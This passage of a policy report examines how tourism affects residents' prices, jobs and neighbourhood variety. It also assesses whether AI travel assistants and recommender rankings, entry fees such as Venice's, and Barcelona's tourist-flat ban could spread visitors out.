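Allen and colleagues estimated that 10% more tourist spending in a place reduced residents' spending there by roughly 4% to 6%. In the raw data, however, tourists and residents tend to spend more in the same places at the same times, probably because both like a sunny beachfront. To isolate the effect of tourism, the researchers used differences between nationalities. Visitors from different countries come in different months, partly because of school holidays, and prefer different parts of the city.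 If many visitors arrive in one month from a country whose tourists favour the beachfront, tourist spending there rises for reasons unrelated to what locals want.

The card data contain no prices, so the researchers inferred them from how much residents cut back. This method can't distinguish a resident who gives up on a café because its prices have risen from one who gives up because of the queue, although both are worse off.

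The draft's estimates of the average effect differ. One method implies that the 70% rise in tourist spending from February to July raises incomes by 2.8% and prices by between 5.6% and 9.9%, for a net loss of about 3% to 7%. (The draft puts the loss at 7.7%, which doesn't follow from its own figures.) A second method, which accounts for how much each area depends on tourists, gives only a modest average loss. Moving from low to high season leaves residents 1.46% worse off in the area at the 10th percentile and 1.14% better off in the area at the 90th. The largest losses are in the inner city and the largest gains are toward the edge.

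These effects are seasonal, occurring over months in which few shops close and few people move. In Amsterdam, the slower changes mattered more because the new mix of shops turned a loss into a gain for two of the three groups.

### Jobs and income

The strongest argument for tourism is the work it creates. Faber and Gaubert used satellite data to measure how attractive beaches were along Mexico's coast, then compared how local economies developed after tourism took off in the mid-20th century. *Betting on beach tourism* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of their study, reports that 10% more hotel revenue in a municipality led to 2.5% more employment and 4% more local output. Factories near the beaches also did better, even if they made nothing for tourists.

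The output figure doesn't adjust for inflation, so part of the 4% may reflect higher prices. Factories near the coast gained at the expense of less touristy places, whose losses cancelled out those gains nationally. Mexico still gained overall, mostly from tourism itself. Faber and Gaubert found no sign that tourism held back long-run development, which had been the main worry about an industry with little innovation.

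Mexico gained partly because more tourists spent money there. Recommendations that only move visitors between districts of one city would bring much smaller gains, since the jobs would mostly move with the visitors. An assistant could still help the whole city by persuading people to stay longer or sending them to a good restaurant that would otherwise have closed. Hidalgo and Velázquez report that short-term rentals increase local trade most in areas that started with few businesses or hotels.

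*Living With Tourists* (Chaves Fonseca, 2019) found that Airbnb activity in Madrid increased the number of restaurants and low-wage jobs. The journalist Escudé Macià (2025) reports in *Wealthy tourists, underpaid staff* that Barcelona is trying to attract richer visitors while many of its tourism workers remain poorly paid.

*Tourism in Barcelona*, an opinion essay published by Barcelona City Council, argues that tourism mostly creates jobs for people from elsewhere. It cites the Balearic Islands, where the number of workers has grown by 46% since the start of the century and, according to the essay, five out of six were born outside the region. This is a reason to doubt that the original residents get most of the benefit. But people who move to Mallorca for better wages also benefit, and a study of existing residents would leave out their gains.

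### Are destinations becoming more alike?

A district can lose variety when souvenir shops replace a butcher, a cobbler and a stationer. Cities can also become more alike when the same style of café opens in all of them. Showing each change requires different evidence.

In the Madrid records, businesses for visitors replaced businesses for residents. This changes the mix of trade but doesn't necessarily make it less varied. If a Korean restaurant, a cocktail bar and a gallery replaced three grocers, the street would be more varied but less useful to the people who live there.

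In Amsterdam, tourist businesses increased in nearly every neighborhood between 2011 and 2017. The number of nurseries fell in 58% of neighborhoods, with a median decline of 32%. Tourism explains only part of this decline, because families with children also became a smaller share of the population in most neighborhoods. Still, the growth of tourist businesses almost everywhere made the neighborhoods more alike in at least one respect.

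Almagro and Domínguez-Iino also simulated what would happen if all residents had the same tastes. Most kinds of business spread more evenly across the city's districts than when tastes differed. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.58 to 0.32 for food shops and from 0.56 to 0.43 for restaurants. Visitors who want similar things and stay in every part of the city might therefore make its districts more alike, although the researchers did not test this.

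The Amsterdam and Madrid studies each follow one city, so they can't show whether cities are becoming more alike. But this could happen without cities copying each other. Suppose 10% of the businesses in each of two cities sell the same things to tourists, and the other 90% have nothing in common. If the tourist businesses grow to 30% in both cities, the overlap triples.

But tourists also travel to find what they can't get at home. They may keep a flamenco bar or a pancake house open after locals have lost interest, in which case tourism preserves a difference between cities. Business registers wouldn't show this, because they list both a tapas bar and a burger place as restaurants. They also wouldn't show that a family bistro had turned into a brunch café.

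Researchers could test a traveller's impression that cafés in Lisbon and Seoul are alike. They would need menus, prices or photographs from the same streets over many years, in cities with many visitors and cities with few. If cafés became more alike at the same rate in both groups, tourism would be an unlikely cause, since fashions in coffee and furniture also spread among people who don't travel.

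### Would a café change to please an AI?

Business owners have a reason to adapt to AI assistants, since Pitenin's Bali audit linked having a website and listed prices to being recommended. Companies already sell help with becoming visible to AI, so some owners are presumably paying for it.

None of this shows that any café has changed what it serves. A café can add prices to its website in an afternoon, which may help customers and doesn't affect the neighborhood. Changing the menu, décor or opening hours would affect the neighborhood, but it costs more, and the correlations in the Bali audit don't show that it would lead to more AI recommendations.

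Even a real change would be hard to attribute to AI. An owner who adds oat milk and better wifi because remote workers ask for them would do the same if nobody used a chatbot. The evidence would be stronger if venues made changes that customers hardly notice but that lead assistants to recommend a venue more often, especially if these changes spread fastest among venues that depend on tourists. Researchers could look for such changes by comparing archived menus and websites from before and after travellers began asking AI for advice. They could also pay for a random half of a group of restaurants to rewrite their websites, then check whether assistants named those restaurants more often.

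## Attempts to spread visitors

Attempts to spread visitors can also show what influences crowding. If a crowd thins out after a company changes its recommendations, those recommendations had some influence on it. If the crowd stays until the city charges for entry or withdraws rental licences, prices and rules matter more there. So far, researchers have tested new rankings almost entirely on computers, while cities have tried fees and rental limits on real visitors.

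### Ranking restaurants by how local they are

Çelik and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, designed a ranking that favours restaurants where locals eat. Using Yelp reviews from Philadelphia, they scored each reviewer by the share of their reviews that were about places in the city. Someone with nine out of ten reviews in Philadelphia scores 0.9, and a tourist with one out of ten scores 0.1. A restaurant's locality is the average score of its reviewers.

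An average from a few reviewers is unreliable, so the researchers pull it toward the city's average by treating every restaurant as if it had five extra reviewers of average locality. If the city average is 0.7, a restaurant with three reviewers who have never reviewed anything outside Philadelphia drops from 1 to 0.81. A restaurant with 100 reviewers who average 0.9 drops only to 0.89, so it counts as more local.

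After converting everything to a common scale, they rank restaurants by

score = (1 − *α*) × (½ popularity + ½ nearness) + *α* × locality

where *α* sets how much locality counts. They tested how well the top ten predicted where people later went:

| Weight on locality (*α*) | Recommended places more local than the city average | Accuracy | Share of all restaurants that appear in anyone's top ten |
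|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.035 | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.036 | 2.1% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.026 | 2.2% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 0.011 | 1.2% |
| 0.4 | 99% | 0.003 | 0.6% |

Giving locality a weight of 0.1 doesn't reduce accuracy. The researchers prefer 0.2, which reduces accuracy by 27% but makes half of the recommendations local. A weight of 0.4 defeats the purpose of spreading visitors, because everyone's lists together contain only about 30 local restaurants, out of more than 5,000 restaurants in the city, compared with about 100 tourist restaurants when locality doesn't count.

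Even at 0.2, the recommended restaurants are still fairly popular. By the study's measure of novelty, their average popularity rank in the city falls from roughly 20th to roughly 45th. Locality is almost unrelated to popularity, so a high locality score doesn't mean that a restaurant has free tables. The ranking doesn't factor in distance for people with no reviews in the city, so first-time visitors would all get the same list, though a real app could use their phones' locations.

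### Recommending places that have room

Ricci, in *Trustworthy Recommender Systems for Social Good*, describes a ranking that takes crowding into account directly. He and Pavel Merinov score each sight by

score = (1 − *w*) × value to the visitor + *w* × value to the city

where the value to the city is positive for a sight that isn't overcrowded and zero for one that is. Suppose the Colosseum is worth 0.9 to a visitor and 0 to the city, and a quiet basilica is worth 0.6 and 1. With *w* at 0.2, the Colosseum wins by 0.72 to 0.68. With *w* at 0.38, the basilica wins by 0.75 to 0.56.

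Merinov and Ricci tested the ranking on simulated tourists who know only some of a city's sights. These tourists choose among the sights they know and the ones the system recommends, and they usually prefer the more valuable ones. A recommendation can therefore change their plans only if it is for a place they hadn't heard of. In Rome, with *w* at 0.38, visits to uncrowded sights rose by 7%, and the tourists were on average no worse off than without recommendations. With some smaller values of *w*, visits to uncrowded sights still rose and the tourists were better off on average. In Florence, these visits rose by at most about 3%.

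If uncrowded sights had 40% of visits to begin with, a 7% rise in their visits would draw only about 5% of visits away from the crowded ones. The loss was also uneven, and a few popular sights in Rome became busier.

In a second set of simulations, crowd-aware advice reduced the harm crowding did to tourists in Verona, while advice based on popularity did not. Neither helped in the much smaller town of Brixen, perhaps because a small town has too few good alternatives.

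### What happens with real tourists

It is hard to find field trials that offered tourists a less crowded alternative and counted how many took it. *A Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion Instrument for Measuring Regional Human Mobility* (2026) notes that tourism researchers have mostly used nudges to encourage small habits, such as reusing hotel towels, rather than to spread visitors out. *Wireless Crowd Detection for Smart Overtourism Mitigation* (2024) describes a plan to put crowd sensors at Pena Palace in Portugal and promote alternative routes through its park. The researchers had tried the sensors only on a university campus.

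The closest field evidence is the New York school trial, in which capped recommendations influenced where students applied. The result may not carry over to travel, because a family has months to consider an unfamiliar high school, while a couple with one afternoon in Rome may not want to risk it on an unfamiliar basilica.

Nobody therefore knows what share of tourists would accept such advice or how much they would enjoy the result. A trial could measure both by offering the alternative to randomly chosen app users, counting visitors at both places, and asking everyone that evening how the day went. It would have to record actual visits because, as Ricci points out, people shown more varied options do not necessarily make more varied choices.

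### When spreading visitors makes things worse

Cities and tourist boards have promoted quieter districts and seasons. EU Tourism Platform's *Spreading tourists to new areas can just create new overtourism hotspots* (2026) describes dispersal as a common response, encouraged by several national and EU initiatives. In September 2026 it also reported an objection from the commentary site Travel Tomorrow that residents of a busy city rely on certain areas and months for a rest from tourists, and that campaigns promoting the outskirts or the off-season take these away.

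The objection is an argument without data, but simple arithmetic shows when it holds. Suppose the old town has 900 visitors a day and a quiet quarter has none, and a campaign moves 100 people from one to the other. The effect on total harm depends on how harm grows with the number of visitors, *n*:

| Harm in each district | Old town | Quiet quarter | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises ever faster (*n*²/1,000) | 810 to 640 | 0 to 10 | −160 |
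| Rises in proportion (*n*) | 900 to 800 | 0 to 100 | 0 |
| Rises fastest at first (10√*n*) | 300 to 283 | 0 to 100 | +83 |

The units are arbitrary, so only the direction of each change matters. Spreading visitors out reduces total harm if each extra visitor to a place does more harm than the one before, and increases it if the first visitors do the most harm.

In the same city, each extra visitor probably does more harm than the last in some ways and less in others. Ten tourists on a bus cause no trouble, but a full bus leaves residents at the stop. The first tour group in a quiet courtyard may destroy most of its value to neighbours, so that the fifth hardly matters. The Berlin study found that each extra short-term rental tended to have a smaller effect on rents where there were already many such rentals. If that is true elsewhere, moving rentals out of the centre would raise rents in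 the new districts by more than it lowered them in the old one. A city could therefore sensibly spread out sightseers during the day while trying to keep overnight guests where they already stay.

A "hidden gem" is the hardest case, because an assistant can recommend it to so many people. Suppose a cove gets 50 visitors a day over a 100-day season, and an assistant recommends it to a million people who ask for somewhere quiet. If 2% of them go, the cove gets 20,000 more visitors, or 200 more a day, which makes it five times as crowded as usual. The same 200 people would add only 2% to a famous beach with 10,000 daily visitors. GPT-4o recommended the same rocks in Bohemian Paradise to most people who wanted quiet, which suggests that this scenario is plausible.

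If the assistant divided its answers among 100 coves, each would get two extra visitors a day. That would ease crowding, but it would be a poor outcome if the arrival of any strangers is harmful. The assistant could also stop naming a cove once enough people were visiting, but it would need a count that included people sent by rival assistants.

### Venice's entry fee

An entry fee can work whether or not visitors follow anyone's advice. Venice introduced one for day-trippers in 2024, charging €5 on selected days in spring and summer. Since 2025, people who pay less than four days ahead have paid €10.

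Tantucci (2024) reports that Venice's monitoring system counted an average of 7,000 more visitors on the 2024 fee days than on the same days of 2023. The city government instead compared the fee days with the peak on 30 April 2023, and reported that none had as many day-trippers (Comune di Venezia, 2024). Neither comparison shows how many people would have come without a fee.

Daily payments have fallen since then:

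| Year | Fee days | Payments | Payments per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29 | 485,062 | 16,700 |
| 2025 | 54 | 723,497 | 13,400 |
| 2026 | 60 | 679,553 | 11,300 |

Average payments per fee day fell about 32% in two years, but the city also doubled the number of fee days. If the added days were quieter, the average would fall even if the fee deterred nobody. Comune di Venezia's *Regolamento per l'istituzione e la disciplina del contributo di accesso* (2025) lists online payments for each fee day of 2025, which allows a fairer comparison. The 29 busiest days of 2025 averaged about 15,200 payments, 9% below the 2024 average, while the average for all 54 days was 22% below it. The 9% may understate the fall, since the 2024 fee days weren't necessarily the busiest of that season.

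Some of the decline would have happened anyway. Overnight stays in the historic centre also fell, by 4.6% in the first five months of 2025, even though overnight guests don't pay the fee. On an average fee day in 2025, about 36,600 guests of hotels and other lodgings were exempt, while about 13,000 people paid. A 9% fall in paying day-trippers would reduce their combined number by little more than 2%.

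In the old-town example, a fee of 3.5 was enough to spread visitors out because another district was a decent substitute. Venice has no close substitute, so someone who has come to northern Italy to see it will probably pay €10. About half of those who paid online in 2025 paid that higher price. The lack of a substitute also suggests that an assistant would have more influence over which part of Venice people visit than over whether they go.

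InTrieste (2026) reports that Venice's preliminary review of the 2026 season found less crowding on the busiest days, but RTL Lëtzebuerg's *650.000 Touristen zënter Abrëll* (2026) reports that visitor numbers had not yet fallen. UNESCO's World Heritage Committee called the effectiveness of the city's visitor fee "not fully demonstrated", according to EconoTimes' *Venice Extends Visitor-Fee Trial to 72 Days as UNESCO Questions Its Effectiveness* (2026).

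The city will extend the fee to 72 days in 2027. Express' *Bis zu 30 Euro* (2026) reported in September that the city planned to charge up to €30, which would be a much better test of whether price deters people. But in November EconoTimes still reported a maximum of €10, and the city has yet to approve the detailed rules.

### What a cap would do in Venice

The fee does not limit numbers, because anyone who pays can enter. A daily cap would, and it might affect relatively few people. The number of paying day-trippers exceeded 15,000 on only 12 of the 54 fee days in 2025, though it reached almost 25,000 on 2 May. A cap of 15,000 would have turned away about 36,000 people over the season, or 5% of those who paid online, and many of them could have come on another day.

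A cap on visitors suits harm that rises steeply with crowding, because it takes effect only on the most crowded days. It also lets a city set the maximum number of visitors directly, whereas with a fee the city has to guess how many people will be put off. But under a cap the city has to decide who gets in. If places go to whoever books first, booking agents that act within seconds would have an advantage over families who plan their day that morning.

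Choosing the right number of visitors is also difficult. The World Heritage Committee has asked Italy to study how many visitors Venice can accommodate. A travel assistant would need the same figure to determine when to stop recommending the city.

### Barcelona's plan to end tourist flats

Barcelona plans to eliminate all its tourist flats. El Folio's *Barcelona prevé eliminar sus 10.600 pisos turísticos en 2028* (2026) reports that the city had 10,627 licences in October 2026 and will not renew them when they expire on 9 November 2028. The law allows exceptional extensions of up to five years, so some flats could remain until 2033.

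The earlier Barcelona research gives a rough idea of the possible effect on rents. There is an average of 48 licences in each of the study's 221 neighborhoods. If 54 listings raise rents by 1.9%, removing 48 would lower them by about 1.7%, and by more in the areas with the most tourist flats. This assumes that every flat goes to a tenant, which the plan does not require. If only half did, rents would fall by less than 1% on average.

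Barcelona is also trying to stop owners from switching to longer stays, as many did after New York's ban. On 3 November, a joint committee of the city and the Catalan government approved a planning change that lets the city restrict seasonal and room rentals, according to Barna News' *Barcelona Approves Housing Rules to Limit Short-Term Lets* (2026). Seasonal tenants will have to document a reason for their stay, such as work, study or medical treatment. The city still has to write the rules on where the restrictions apply.

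A proposed EU law on affordable housing could complicate the plan. Authorities that want to limit short-term rentals would have to show that the rentals had harmed the availability or affordability of housing for at least three years, according to Tot Barcelona's *Barcelona diu que la Comissió Europea avala la decisió d'eliminar els pisos* (2026). The city government believes the proposal supports its plan, because it accepts that tourist flats can reduce the supply of homes. Apartur, the tourist-flat owners' association, believes the proposal's strict conditions leave the plan without legal backing. The proposal is still at an early stage in parliament.

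If an AI assistant suddenly made a district popular and owners converted flats for visitors, the three-year condition might stop the city from limiting these rentals until many tenants had left.

### What EU law requires of recommenders

The EU's Digital Services Act, which made Google Maps assess its risks to society, also regulates recommenders more directly. According to Ricci, very large platforms must:

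- take the design of their recommenders into account when they assess risks
- pay for an independent audit at least once a year
- offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling
- explain on request how their systems work and how they tested them.

The no-profiling option protects privacy but could make crowding worse, because personalized recommendations can spread demand more evenly, as they did on Spotify.

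These duties apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. Designation requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An assistant built into Google Maps would presumably come under that service's risk assessment. A separate chatbot is harder to classify because it writes its own answers instead of hosting other people's posts, but works much like a search engine when it looks up restaurants on the web. Its duties therefore depend on whether the Commission designates it, regardless of how many people it sends to a particular street.

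The Act also lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study risks to society. With records of what a map app recommended and where its users then went, they could measure the adoption rate instead of inferring it from surveys.

Since May 2026, separate EU rules have required rental platforms to regularly send public authorities data on short-term stays in places where hosts must register. This should make local limits easier to enforce, as similar data did in Chicago. The data show where guests stayed, but not whether an AI suggested the neighborhood. To find that out, researchers would have to combine the data with audits of AI assistants or records from the companies that run them.

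### Who has a reason to act

*Multi-Stakeholder Recommendation* (Zheng, 2017) notes that traditional recommenders account only for the benefit to the user. A company that runs a travel assistant has some reason to spread visitors out, because its own users dislike crowds. It could safely adopt a ranking like the one in the Rome simulation, which left tourists no worse off. But if it gave users worse advice for the sake of residents, it would risk losing customers.

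A city government has a reason to protect residents, because they can vote it out, but it controls licences and entry fees, not what an AI assistant recommends. Its interests are also mixed. Venice collected €5.2 million from its entry fee in 2026, and in 2025 it used at least €1.5 million of the proceeds to lower waste charges. This compensates residents a little for the crowds, but it also gives the city a reason to keep the fee low enough that people still come.

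If an assistant starts to recommend quieter streets, restaurants there gain customers and those beside a famous square lose them. People who live on the quieter streets may not want the extra visitors, and assistants don't ask them before recommending a place.
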